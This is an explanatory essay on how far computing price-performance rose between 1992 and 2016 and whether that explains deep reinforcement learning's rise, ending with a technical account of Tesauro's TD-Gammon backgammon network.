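# Cheaper computing and the rise of deep reinforcement learning

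## The claim that computers became 10,000 times faster per dollar

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program isn't shown the correct action. It acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward later. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with several layers estimates how promising a situation is or chooses the next action. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play Atari video games, Go and StarCraft II, and AI companies now use it to train language models. A backgammon program successfully combined neural networks and reinforcement learning in 1992, but the combination drew wide attention only in the mid-2010s. A common explanation for the delay is that computing was too expensive.

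In 2016, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for early work on both reinforcement learning and neural networks, cited cheaper computing to explain the rise of deep reinforcement learning. Marina Krakovsky quoted him in *Reinforcement Renaissance*, a Communications of the ACM article prompted by the successes of DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. DeepMind had built a program that taught itself nearly 50 Atari games from the pixels and the score, and its program AlphaGo had just won four games out of five against a Go champion. Krakovsky pointed out that Gerald Tesauro of IBM had combined reinforcement learning with a neural network in 1992, in the backgammon program TD-Gammon. "Back then, computers were 10,000 times slower per dollar," Schmidhuber said, so "you couldn't have very deep networks because those are harder to train." He called deep reinforcement learning "just a buzzword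 for traditional reinforcement learning combined with deeper neural networks".

He was making three independent claims. The first is that price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar buys, rose by a factor of 10,000, which old prices can confirm or refute. The second is that networks were shallow in 1992 because machines were slow. The third, implied by his remark about the buzzword, is that the learning method had hardly changed, so Tesauro's approach with more layers and faster chips should give roughly what DeepMind had. We can test the second and third claims against the programs that learned Atari games, Go and then harder games, by looking at how deep each program's network was, what hardware trained it, and which new algorithms it needed.

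### Ten thousand and a million

There are also larger figures, including one from Schmidhuber himself. In *Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2019) described the computers his laboratory used in 1990 and 1991 as "about a million times slower per dollar than today". That is a hundred times his figure for TD-Gammon, though the starting date is only a year or two earlier.

The two statements make sense as roundings of one rule of thumb. According to Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941, when Konrad Zuse's Z3 managed about one operation per second. That is a factor of 10,000 in twenty years and a million in thirty. The rule gives about 63,000 for the 24 years from 1992 to 2016, which he rounded down to 10,000, and about half a million for 1990–91 to 2019, which he rounded up to a million. The dates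 therefore explain a factor of eight between his two statements, and the rounding explains the rest.

He uses the numbers just as loosely elsewhere. On Serious Science he gave the same factor of 10,000 for a different period, comparing the computers of the 1980s with those of the 1960s. The 2026 edition of his retrospective still has "a million", although by his own rule the figure should have grown 25-fold in the seven years since 2019. So it seems fair to treat the 10,000 as a claim about rough magnitude. A true value of 5,000 or 30,000 would hardly count against it, but 500 would. Measured price trends show whether the claim holds.

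Jeff Dean's figure of a million is a different quantity. Dean, now Google's chief scientist, wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks with many processors at once. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) recalled being convinced that using sixty-four processors instead of one would let networks solve more interesting tasks. He wrote that networks actually needed about a million times the computing power of 1990 before they made headway on challenging problems, and that computers that powerful began to appear in about 2008. He repeated the figure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, this time remembering 32 processors. In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, he said that larger data sets were also needed.

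Dean counts total computing power, while Schmidhuber counts computing power per dollar. By Schmidhuber's rule, computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only about 4,000 in the 18 years from 1990 to 2008. If total computing power grew a million-fold by then, bigger budgets, more processors and longer runs would have to account for the remaining factor of 250. Dean credits Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and does not break the increase down by source. His statement also concerns neural networks in general, and above all speech and image recognition, so a board game might need much less computing power.

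### Delayed reward, and why a table fails

In supervised learning, the usual way to train image recognition, people label each example with the right answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't use these labels, but its training signal is weaker. In many games the only feedback is a 1 for a win or a −1 for a loss at the end. Even when a game keeps a running score, a learner typically takes hundreds of actions before the score rises, Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, told Communications of the ACM. Working out which of those actions led to the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

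When a game's result comes long after the moves that led to it, a program needs a great many games to tell good moves from luck. A player can win despite a blunder, so one result carries little information about any single move. A program that starts the Atari game Pong with no knowledge needs tens of thousands of plays to become proficient.

In a tiny game, the learner could store the best action for every situation in a lookup table. Noughts and crosses has nine squares, each empty or marked with a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3<sup>9</sup>, or 19,683, arrangements. A Go board has 361 points with three possible states each, which makes 3<sup>361</sup> arrangements, a number with 173 digits. Many of those arrangements break the rules of Go, but the legal ones are still too many for any computer to store. A learner in a large game will almost never meet the same middle-game position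 twice, so it needs some way to recognise that a new position resembles old ones. Neural networks do this by extracting general features from particular examples and giving similar answers to similar inputs.

Schmidhuber qualified the successes of 2016 by noting that in Go and most Atari games, the current board or screen contains everything a player needs to choose the next move, which specialists call the Markov property. A robot sees only part of its surroundings and must remember the rest. Games with hidden information, such as StarCraft II and Stratego, pose the same difficulty.

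### Networks, depth and fading signals

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from other neurons by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result on. Learning means finding weights that make the network behave as desired. Depth is the number of successive stages with adjustable weights between input and output. In a network whose signals run in only one direction, it equals the number of layers after the input. The experts Schmidhuber consulted for his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) could not agree on where shallow learning ends and deep learning begins. His own definition of "very deep" covers only problems of depth greater than ten, whereas networks of five layers are commonly called deep.

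The standard training method, backpropagation, measures the error at the output and sends it backwards through the layers to work out how each weight should change. By the late 1980s researchers had found that this worked badly in networks with many layers. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's, identified a main reason in 1991. The error signal tends to shrink rapidly or grow out of bounds as it passes back through the layers. If each layer halves the signal, less than a thousandth of it is left after ten layers, and the early layers learn very little. A signal that doubles at each layer instead becomes about a thousand times too strong.

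That obstacle is mathematical, and a faster computer does not remove it. Schmidhuber reports getting around it on the machines of the time. He stacked recurrent networks, which feed their own output back in as input, and trained each one to predict its next input and pass only the inputs it failed to predict to the network above. This made the sequence shorter and easier at each level, and by 1993 the system was solving tasks of depth greater than 1,000. Taken literally, "you couldn't have very deep networks" conflicts with his own results.

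It is easier to defend the weaker claim that large networks of many layers were too expensive to train on realistic data. Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that ordinary processors quickly ran out of memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can move data in and out of memory, and that this ruled out training networks with multiple layers. Much of the specialised AI hardware of the 1980s did not help because it was built for logic programming. Dean similarly argues in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) that many of the key ideas date from the 1960s to the 1990s, but that it took two more decades of faster hardware before large networks could learn from realistic collections of photographs instead of toy problems.

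Graphics processors (GPUs) finally made deep learning fast enough for large applications. They do many operations in parallel, and the video game market had driven down their price. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) puts the gain from hardware over the preceding decades at roughly 50,000-fold by one measure, but still finds deep learning too slow for large applications in 2009. Moving the work to GPUs made it a further 5 to 15 times faster at first, and more than 35 times faster by 2012. This is good evidence that cheap parallel arithmetic mattered for recognising images, but it is only suggestive for reinforcement learning, where the learner must also generate its own data.

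### From dollars to operations

Training takes so many operations because the total multiplies three large numbers: the connections in the network, the training examples, and the passes over the data. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, gives the count for a standard network. Running one example forwards takes about two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. Sending the error back takes about four more, so the total is about six times the product of the three numbers.

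Training a network with 10,000 connections on a million positions takes 60 billion operations. With 10 million connections and a billion positions, the total is a million times larger. Reinforcement learning also requires computation that these totals leave out, because the program has to run the game and use its own network to choose moves before it has anything to learn from.

The link from operations to money is an identity:

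**training compute = price-performance × spending × running time**

Price-performance is measured in FLOP per second per dollar. Multiplying it by the machines' cost in dollars gives their speed, and multiplying that speed by the number of seconds they run gives the total number of operations. This calculation needs two adjustments before it can be used.

Chips never sustain their advertised peak speed, because they wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak. Training OpenAI's image model ImageGPT, for instance, took about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed 30 percent of peak, that comes to 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

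The other adjustment is for hardware life. A developer who trains for a month still owns the machines afterwards, so only part of their price should count toward the run. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) assumes that hardware lasts two years, so a year-long run costs half the purchase price. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) instead assumes that a chip loses value as better ones appear, keeping about 72 percent after one year, so the same run costs roughly 30 percent of the price. Such choices can change a cost estimate by half or more, which matters when comparing systems whose costs different people have estimated.

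The invented figures below start with a $1,000 machine that runs for one hour. Every other row has 10,000 times as many operations. For simplicity, the machines run at full speed and last two years.

| Change | FLOP/s per dollar | Price of machines | Hours | Total FLOP | Cost charged to the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | $1,000 | 1 | 3.6 billion | 6 cents |
| Cheaper computing | 10 million | $1,000 | 1 | 36 trillion | 6 cents |
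| More machines | 1,000 | $10 million | 1 | 36 trillion | $571 |
| Longer run | 1,000 | $1,000 | 10,000 | 36 trillion | $571 |
| A mixture | 100,000 | $10,000 | 10 | 36 trillion | $5.71 |

Only cheaper computing allows more computation at the same cost. A longer run costs more even when nobody buys new hardware, because it uses up more of the machine's life. Run length is also limited. Ten thousand hours is nearly fourteen months, and Epoch AI gives economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

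The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that the speed of each chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. Faster chips therefore account for only about a quarter of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the faster chips also cost more, cheaper computing accounts for even less.

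Better algorithms, unlike cheaper hardware, reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given result. If a new method reaches the same playing strength with a hundredth of the training compute, a hundredfold increase in compute achieves what would have taken a 10,000-fold increase with the old method. Someone who saw only the playing strength could not tell whether it came from the new method or from the larger increase in compute. This saving in operations is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is different from sample efficiency, the number of games or frames a method needs. A program that stores its games and trains on each of them many times needs fewer games but may do more arithmetic in total.

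## How far the price of computing has fallen since 1992

Published rates of improvement imply that price-performance rose between 1,300-fold and 150,000-fold from 1992 to 2016, and most imply an increase greater than Schmidhuber's factor of 10,000. The range is wide because researchers measured different kinds of speed, used different prices and chose different machines.

### How a price-performance series is built

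The oldest common measure of speed is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary command to the processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. MIPS describes ordinary computing well enough, but FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, better suits training neural networks, which is nearly all arithmetic. Researchers can measure FLOP/s by timing a real calculation, usually LINPACK, a benchmark that solves simultaneous equations. Or they can take the peak figure from the chip's specification sheet, which assumes that every arithmetic unit is always busy.

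No single benchmark works for decades, because a test that kept a 1992 computer busy finishes almost instantly on a later one. The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, therefore linked several benchmarks to compare 253 devices, starting with manual arithmetic. He measured the early devices by how fast they could add, later ones by instructions per second, and the newest by SPEC, a suite of programs that includes file compression, chess and image recognition. To check the links, he compared a 1.7 GHz Dell computer directly with manual arithmetic. The Dell was 470 billion times faster, close to the 410 billion in his index. Benchmarks agree less well over short periods. For the same 30 personal computers over eleven months, performance per dollar rose by 38 percent a year on one test and 24 percent on another.

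The price of computing can mean the price of a chip, of a complete computer, or of an hour's use of the computer. Nordhaus estimated the cost of use, assuming 10 percent interest, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. His prices are for complete computers, so they include much more than the processor. In late 2005, a Dell that sold for $809 contained a processor that cost $218. Statisticians who track the price of all the parts together find a much slower fall. The US government's index for personal computers fell by 28.6 percent a year between 1990 and 2004, while Nordhaus's price of computing power fell by 57.5 percent a year between 1990 and 2002.

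Adjusting for inflation matters little when the estimates differ a hundredfold. Nordhaus used the price index for the whole economy. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses US consumer prices, because nobody publishes a comprehensive index for AI hardware and services, and consumer prices at least reflect what else the money could have bought. Consumer prices rose by about 71 percent from 1992 to 2016, so leaving out the adjustment would lower any estimate for those years by about 40 percent.

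The choice of machines matters more, because a series can follow the typical machine on sale, the best bargain each month, or the machines people bought, and these can improve at different rates.

The sources also calculate percentage growth differently. Nordhaus uses natural logarithms, so his 74.3 percent a year for 1985 to 1995 means that a dollar bought about 110 percent more computing each year. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, use base-ten logarithms, so their 14.2 percent a year for GPUs means about 39 percent more. From here on, annual growth rates are ordinary percentages unless marked as logarithmic.

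### Tenfold every four to eight years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, compared the main long-run studies in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) to learn how soon the hardware would be cheap. An early version of Nordhaus's study estimated that computing power per dollar had grown 55 percent a year since 1940, or tenfold about every five years. It grew less than 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80 percent a year from 1980, or tenfold every four years.

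Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the trend to make a forecast for a 2008 report on simulating brains. According to AI Impacts, they found that MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold every 5.6 years (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9) and FLOP/s per dollar on LINPACK every 7.7 years (6.5 to 9.2). They too found that growth was slow in the 1970s and 1980s and then sped up, with MIPS per dollar most recently growing tenfold every 3.5 years.

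Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, extended an older data set with prices and speeds from hardware review sites. They concluded that computing speed per dollar, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and adjusted for inflation, was still growing exponentially. AI Impacts calculated from their data that MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years since 1940, and every four years from 2000 to 2014. It also noted that the series appears to fall sharply in its last few years.

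These studies agree partly because they share data. Nordhaus, like Muehlhauser and Rieber, drew heavily on figures collected by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Sandberg and Bostrom used John McCallum's list of processor prices and speeds, and Nordhaus's 2007 study also took its performance data up to 2003 from McCallum. Their agreement on about five years is therefore weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be.

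No single rate fits every period, either. Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues tested six long data sets on information technology, including one for the speed of computation, and rejected steady exponential growth in all six. So the average rate over seventy years is a poor guide to the rate over the 24 years that matter here.

### The factor for 1992 to 2016

If price-performance grows tenfold every *T* years, it grows by a factor of 10<sup>24/*T*</sup> in 24 years. Small differences in *T* become large differences in the result:

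| Assumed rate | Basis | Factor, 1992 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every 7.7 years | LINPACK speed per dollar, long-run average | 1,300 |
| Tenfold every 5.6 years | MIPS per dollar, long-run average | 19,000 |
| Tenfold every 5 years | MIPS per dollar since 1940 | 63,000 |
| Tenfold every 4 years to 2011, then every 12 years | Rates for the period itself | 150,000 |

The lowest figure is the least certain. Sandberg and Bostrom's confidence interval for LINPACK is consistent with any figure from 400 to 4,900. Their average also includes the slow 1970s and 1980s, which lie outside the period, and neither they nor AI Impacts calculated a separate LINPACK rate for recent years. The highest figure uses AI Impacts' rate for the 25 years before 2015, followed by the slowdown it found from about 2011. If prices fell tenfold every 10 or 16 years during the slowdown, the result would be about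 180,000 or 115,000, respectively.

At Nordhaus's logarithmic growth rates of 74.3 percent a year until 1995 and 60.8 percent afterwards, price-performance grew about 7,500-fold between 1992 and 2006, ten years before Schmidhuber made his remark. A single trend line through Nordhaus's data for 1990 to 2002 is less steep and gives about 3,100-fold growth from 1992 to 2006. Coyle and Hampton, who had his data workbook, put the fall in his series at about four orders of magnitude between 1990 and 2010. That is Schmidhuber's factor of 10,000, but in twenty years instead of 24.

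A 10,000-fold fall in price is therefore roughly right, though if anything too low. Only the LINPACK average gives a much smaller figure, and the rates that best fit the period give one fifteen times as large.

### An IBM workstation and an Nvidia graphics processor

Trend lines average over many machines, so it is worth checking them against two real ones. In January 1992 IBM, Tesauro's employer, added five models to its RS/6000 family of scientific workstations. The press release from IBM (1992) has list prices and LINPACK speeds, which IBM measured on pre-production machines using 64-bit numbers:

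| RS/6000 model | List price | Measured FLOP/s | FLOP/s per 1992 dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220, without a disk | $6,345 | 6.5 million | 1,020 |
| 340 | $18,895 | 14.8 million | 780 |
| 350 | $26,895 | 18.6 million | 690 |
| 560 | $64,110 | 30.5 million | 480 |

The fastest model gave less than half as much speed per dollar as the cheapest. Speed per dollar was also rising quickly. Two years earlier, the family's cheapest model cost $12,995 and ran at 7.4 million FLOP/s, or about 570 FLOP/s per dollar, according to IBM's *RISC system/6000 POWERstations AND POWERservers set the pace for price/performance* (1990).

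The 2016 figure is for the P100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia launched that year. It is derived from a 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, which counts bit-operations, or operations multiplied by the number of binary digits in the numbers they handle. Nvidia's GB300, a 2025 chip, delivers about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per 2025 dollar. Epoch AI calculates that this makes it about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at launch. The P100 therefore delivered about 39 billion bit-operations per second per dollar, which is equivalent to 1.2 billion operations on 32-bit numbers or 600 million on 64-bit numbers.

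Consumer prices rose about 2.3-fold between 1992 and 2025, so the Model 340 cost about $44,000 in 2025 dollars and delivered about 340 FLOP/s per dollar. Dividing the P100's FLOP/s per dollar by this figure gives a ratio in the millions, but that overstates the P100's advantage. The P100's speed is a theoretical peak and its price is for the card alone, while the Model 340's speed was measured and its price covers a complete workstation with a screen. The next table corrects for these differences one at a time.

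| P100 compared with the RS/6000 Model 340 | Ratio of speed per dollar |
|---|---|
| P100 at its 32-bit peak | 3.5 million |
| P100 at its 64-bit peak | 1.8 million |
| P100 at 30 to 50 percent of its 64-bit peak | 530,000 to 890,000 |
| The same, plus a host computer at 2.7 times the price of the card | 140,000 to 240,000 |
| The same, with the workstation at an educational discount | 70,000 to 120,000 |

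The range of 30 to 50 percent is typical of large training runs. The allowance for a host computer is based on the $809 Dell, in which everything else cost 2.7 times as much as the processor. That ratio is surely too high for an expensive graphics card. The last row is based on the announcement letter from IBM (1992), which priced the Model 340 without a screen at $13,900 and offered qualifying institutions a 30 percent discount.

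Even when every correction counts against the P100, the ratio is at least seven times Schmidhuber's figure. The corrections arguably go too far, because neural networks do not need 64-bit numbers, and using shorter ones doubled the P100's speed but helped the workstation little. A fair estimate of the ratio for this pair is probably several hundred thousand. The trend lines give lower ratios because most of them follow general-purpose processors, and AI Impacts found in 2017 that GPUs were substantially cheaper per operation than any of the alternatives it examined.

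### Why arithmetic became so cheap

Until the early 2000s, most of the gain came from smaller transistors. Manufacturers could fit more of them onto a chip of the same size, and each one switched faster. The chip did not get hotter, because its power consumption depended on its area and not on the number of transistors, a regularity called Dennard scaling. Manufacturers could therefore keep raising the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. The Model 340 ran at 33 million steps per second, and the processor in the Dell of late 2005 ran at 3 billion, about ninety times as many. Existing programs ran faster without being rewritten.

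Dennard scaling ended around 2004. Transistors kept shrinking, but faster clocks now produced more heat than a chip could shed, so clock speeds stalled. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. A program had to divide its work among the cores to benefit.

A conventional processor (CPU) devotes much of its area to running one sequence of instructions quickly, including circuits that predict the next instruction and keep recently used data nearby. A graphics processor (GPU) gives up much of that and uses the space for arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Manufacturers designed it that way to calculate the colours of millions of pixels. Neural networks involve the same kind of work, since the outputs of the neurons in a layer can be calculated independently of one another. Programming GPUs for anything but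 graphics became practical only in the mid-2000s, so Epoch AI leaves GPUs from before 2006 out of its price series.

Chip designers also saved money by using shorter numbers. A 16-bit number takes up half the memory of a 32-bit one, and a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers needs far fewer transistors. Networks tolerate the rounding errors because training adjusts the weights in many small, noisy steps anyway. Pilz, Heim and Brown estimate in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that this and similar specialisation improved performance by up to a factor of ten. The gain seems to be mostly a one-off, since Epoch AI found that price-performance among 91 GPUs with 16-bit figures doubled every 2.3 years, not significantly faster than for 32-bit numbers.

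The same choice made computing more expensive for scientists who needed 64-bit numbers, even as it became cheaper for researchers training neural networks. In its 2017 data, AI Impacts found no progress in 64-bit performance per dollar for five years, and then a marked decline. It suspected that manufacturers were giving up 64-bit performance in favour of 32-bit speed.

Google's TPUs are more specialised than GPUs. They are built to multiply matrices, the rectangular tables of numbers that store a network's weights, and they leave out graphics functions. DeepMind later used them for Go. Whether TPUs are cheaper than GPUs depends on who is paying. At first outsiders could only rent them, and AI Impacts estimated that a dollar bought about one billion FLOP/s, less than on the best GPUs. Google pays only what its manufacturing partners charge, and at that price the sixth-generation TPU v6e has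 about two and a half times the price-performance of Nvidia's GB300, according to Epoch AI's 2026 figures.

### What a program gains if it cannot run in parallel

This parallel hardware does not speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. Such a calculation runs on one core, and single cores have improved slowly since about 2004. Most programs mix sequential and parallel work. If a tenth of a program's running time is strictly sequential, a thousand cores make it not quite ten times faster, because that tenth still takes just as long.

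Coyle and Hampton compared processor prices with two kinds of score from the SPEC benchmarks. The "speed" score is based on how long a computer takes to finish one task, and the "rate" score on how many tasks it completes in a given time. Extra cores raise rate scores but have little effect on speed scores. Between 2000 and 2022, the cost of computing fell almost a thousandfold by the rate scores, but only a little more than tenfold by the speed scores. On one of the speed tests, for decimal arithmetic, the cost rose after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have contributed to the rise.

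In Coyle and Hampton's data, the price-performance of ordinary processors grew 240- to 260-fold from 2000 to 2016 by the rate scores and 16- to 35-fold by the speed scores. Nordhaus's rates add a factor of about 190 for 1992 to 2000. Multiplying the two gives a total gain from 1992 to 2016 of nearly 50,000-fold for work that many cores can share and roughly 3,000- to 7,000-fold for work that they cannot. Both totals are rough because they join a series for complete computers to one for bare chips. The ratio between them is more reliable, since it comes entirely from Coyle and Hampton's data.

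By this estimate, Schmidhuber's figure of 10,000 is slightly too high for a sequential program and much too low for arithmetic on a GPU. Reinforcement learning needs both kinds of computing. Training the network is parallel arithmetic, but playing a game is sequential because the learner can't choose its second move before seeing the reply to its first. Running many copies of the game at once helps only if the learning method can use experience collected that way.

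### The slowdown after 2011 and the recovery

In 2017, AI Impacts concluded that computing power per dollar was no longer growing tenfold every four years, as it had before. GPU peak speeds and launch prices listed on Wikipedia suggested tenfold growth every 10 to 16 years, while archived GPU data from the benchmarking site Passmark suggested every 12 years. For the Passmark estimate, AI Impacts tracked a card slightly below the best value on each page, because the figures for the best value fluctuated and looked like errors. The slower pace held from 2011 to 2017.

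AI Impacts noted that the sources for these data often gave FLOP/s without explaining how it was measured, and that prices varied by seller and by month. It also warned that it had found mistakes mainly when a result looked unbelievable, so the remaining mistakes probably bias the data towards results it expected.

Epoch AI later assembled a larger set of 470 GPUs, released between 2006 and 2021, and found faster growth. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years across the full set, which is tenfold every eight years. For the 26 models that researchers had used for notable machine-learning systems, it doubled every 2.07 years. People usually quote this second figure for AI hardware, but with so few chips the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch AI prefers an estimate of about 2.5 years. It suspects that AI laboratories moved from middling GPUs to better ones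 over time, which would make the trend for the 26 models steeper even if the hardware on sale improved no faster.

Much of the disagreement with AI Impacts comes from the choice of machines. When Epoch AI looked only at the GPU with the best price-performance in each month, the doubling time lengthened to 2.95 years, which means a tenfold improvement in just under ten years. That is almost within the range found by AI Impacts, which also tracked the cheapest hardware. Coyle and Hampton reanalysed Epoch AI's data, allowing the trend to change in 2015, and found growth of about 39 percent a year before 2015 and 21 percent after. The later rate gives a doubling time of 3.7 years, which matches the Passmark figure. The slowdown therefore looks real, but its date is uncertain, because AI Impacts found it was under way by 2011 and Coyle and Hampton chose 2015 partly to divide their data into similar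 periods.

Growth has since recovered. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of the chips that companies bought for AI from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 finds that a dollar bought 49 percent more performance each year (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent). At 49 percent, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years and grows tenfold in a little under six years, close to the five years in Schmidhuber's rule. Comparing just the P100 and the GB300 gives the same rate, since a 37-fold gain over nine years is also 49 percent a year.

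The method differs from that of the older series, which count every model equally whether it sold a thousand units or a million. For each quarter Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all chips sold by the total amount that buyers paid:

**performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)**

The average rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second per dollar to 1.4 trillion. Popular chips count for more in this average, so it can jump when buyers switch to a new generation. Performance per dollar grew only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. A trend fitted to three years of data with one such jump is an unreliable basis for a forecast.

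The estimate also uses peak speeds, so it misses any change in the share of that speed that real programs reach. Prices cover the chip or module but not the server around it, and the estimate uses one price for each chip's whole time on sale, except for Nvidia's H100 and H200. Epoch AI enters Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. This makes Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 look two to three times as cost-effective as Nvidia's GB300. But the Google and Amazon chips made up only about 5 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and without them average performance per dollar would have been about 6 percent lower.

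## TD-Gammon: backgammon on a 1992 workstation

TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself on a single IBM RS/6000 workstation. Gerald Tesauro wrote it at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center to test whether a neural network could learn a difficult task from delayed reward, which the theory of the time gave little reason to expect.

In backgammon, two players roll dice to move fifteen pieces each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. The first to get every piece off the board wins, and the win counts double (a "gammon") if the loser has not yet removed any. Landing on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the start of its route, and a row of occupied points blocks the opponent. Chess programs of the period searched many moves ahead, but backgammon has too many possible continuations for that. Each of the 21 possible dice rolls allows about 20 legal moves, so looking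 one move further multiplies the number of positions by about 400, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A backgammon program therefore has to judge positions well without looking far ahead.

### Learning from the next prediction

The network in Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992) had 198 inputs, at most one layer of hidden units (the neurons between input and output), and four outputs. For each of the board's 24 points, four inputs record White's pieces: one each for one, two and three pieces, and a fourth for any number beyond three. Four more do the same for Black, for a total of 192. The other six show how many pieces are off the board or waiting to re-enter it, and whose turn it is. The outputs estimate the chances of each side winning an ordinary game or a gammon. The inputs include no expert concepts, such as the strength of a blockade.

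To choose a move, the program runs the position after each legal move through the network and takes the one with the best expected score for the side to play. It moves for both sides this way. After each move it changes the weights by this rule, given here for one output:

**w<sub>t+1</sub> − w<sub>t</sub> = α (P<sub>t+1</sub> − P<sub>t</sub>) Σ<sub>k=1…t</sub> λ<sup>t−k</sup> ∇<sub>w</sub>P<sub>k</sub>**

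Here w is the list of weights and P<sub>t</sub> is the network's estimate at step t, such as White's chance of winning. Backpropagation calculates the gradient ∇<sub>w</sub>P<sub>k</sub>, which measures how a small increase in each weight would change the estimate for position k. The learning rate α, which Tesauro set at 0.1, controls how much the weights change.

Suppose the network gives White a 60 percent chance of winning, and one move later a 50 percent chance. The difference is −0.1, so the rule shifts the weights to lower the earlier estimate. It also corrects the estimates before that one, each counting λ times as much as the one after it. At Tesauro's setting of 0.7, the 60 percent estimate counts in full, the one before it counts 0.7, the one before that 0.49, and one ten moves back less than 0.03. When the game ends, the actual result takes the place of P<sub>t+1</sub>. The result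 therefore mainly corrects the estimates for the last few positions, and over many games these correct the estimates for earlier ones. Richard Sutton had published the rule in 1988 as TD(λ), for "temporal difference", because it learns from the difference between successive predictions.

Existing proofs that the method settles on the right answer covered only pure prediction by networks without hidden units. TD-Gammon had hidden units, and it also used its predictions to choose its moves, so the games it learned from changed as it learned. It could have settled on a poor strategy that worked well enough against itself. Because it started with random weights, its first moves were random, and its early games often lasted hundreds or even thousands of steps, compared with 50 to 60 for competent players. Tesauro trained networks on the whole game only as a baseline for more sensible methods.

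The networks learned anyway, and they chose moves better than the accuracy of their estimates would suggest. In the endgame positions that Tesauro could check exactly, the estimated chance of winning was typically off by about 10 percent, while the best move was often better than the next by 1 percent or less. This is probably because the positions a player can reach in one move look much alike, so the network's errors in estimating them are similar and largely cancel when it compares them.

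### From intermediate player to near parity with the best

Tesauro's main benchmark was Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems. Human beginners win about 40 percent of games against it, intermediate players about 60 percent and experts about 75 percent. A network with random weights wins about 1 percent. The best self-taught network, with 40 hidden units, won 66.2 percent of 10,000 games.

The same kind of network did worse when Tesauro trained it on more than 15,000 positions for which a human expert had chosen the best move, winning only 59.4 percent of its games against Gammontool. The self-taught network also beat it directly, by 55 percent to 45. The self-taught network won exactly half of 10,000 games against Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which used hand-made features and expert examples and had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. In the Gammontool tests, Gammontool's own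 algorithm played both sides once the opposing pieces had passed each other, which hid the network's weak endgame.

Larger networks did better. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, retested three of the 1992 networks against Gammontool and against Pubeval, a public benchmark program, which they played without help in the endgame:

| Hidden units | Weights, approximately | Training games | Wins against Gammontool | Wins against Pubeval |
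|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 50,000 | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| 20 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 61.9% | 55.7% |
| 40 | 8,000 | 200,000 | 65.5% | 60.2% |

Reaching the level of top players also required human knowledge. In the conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the inputs and doubled the hidden layer to 80 units. The new network won 73 percent of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60 percent against Neurogammon. Because Tesauro changed the features and the size together, these figures do not show how much each change contributed.

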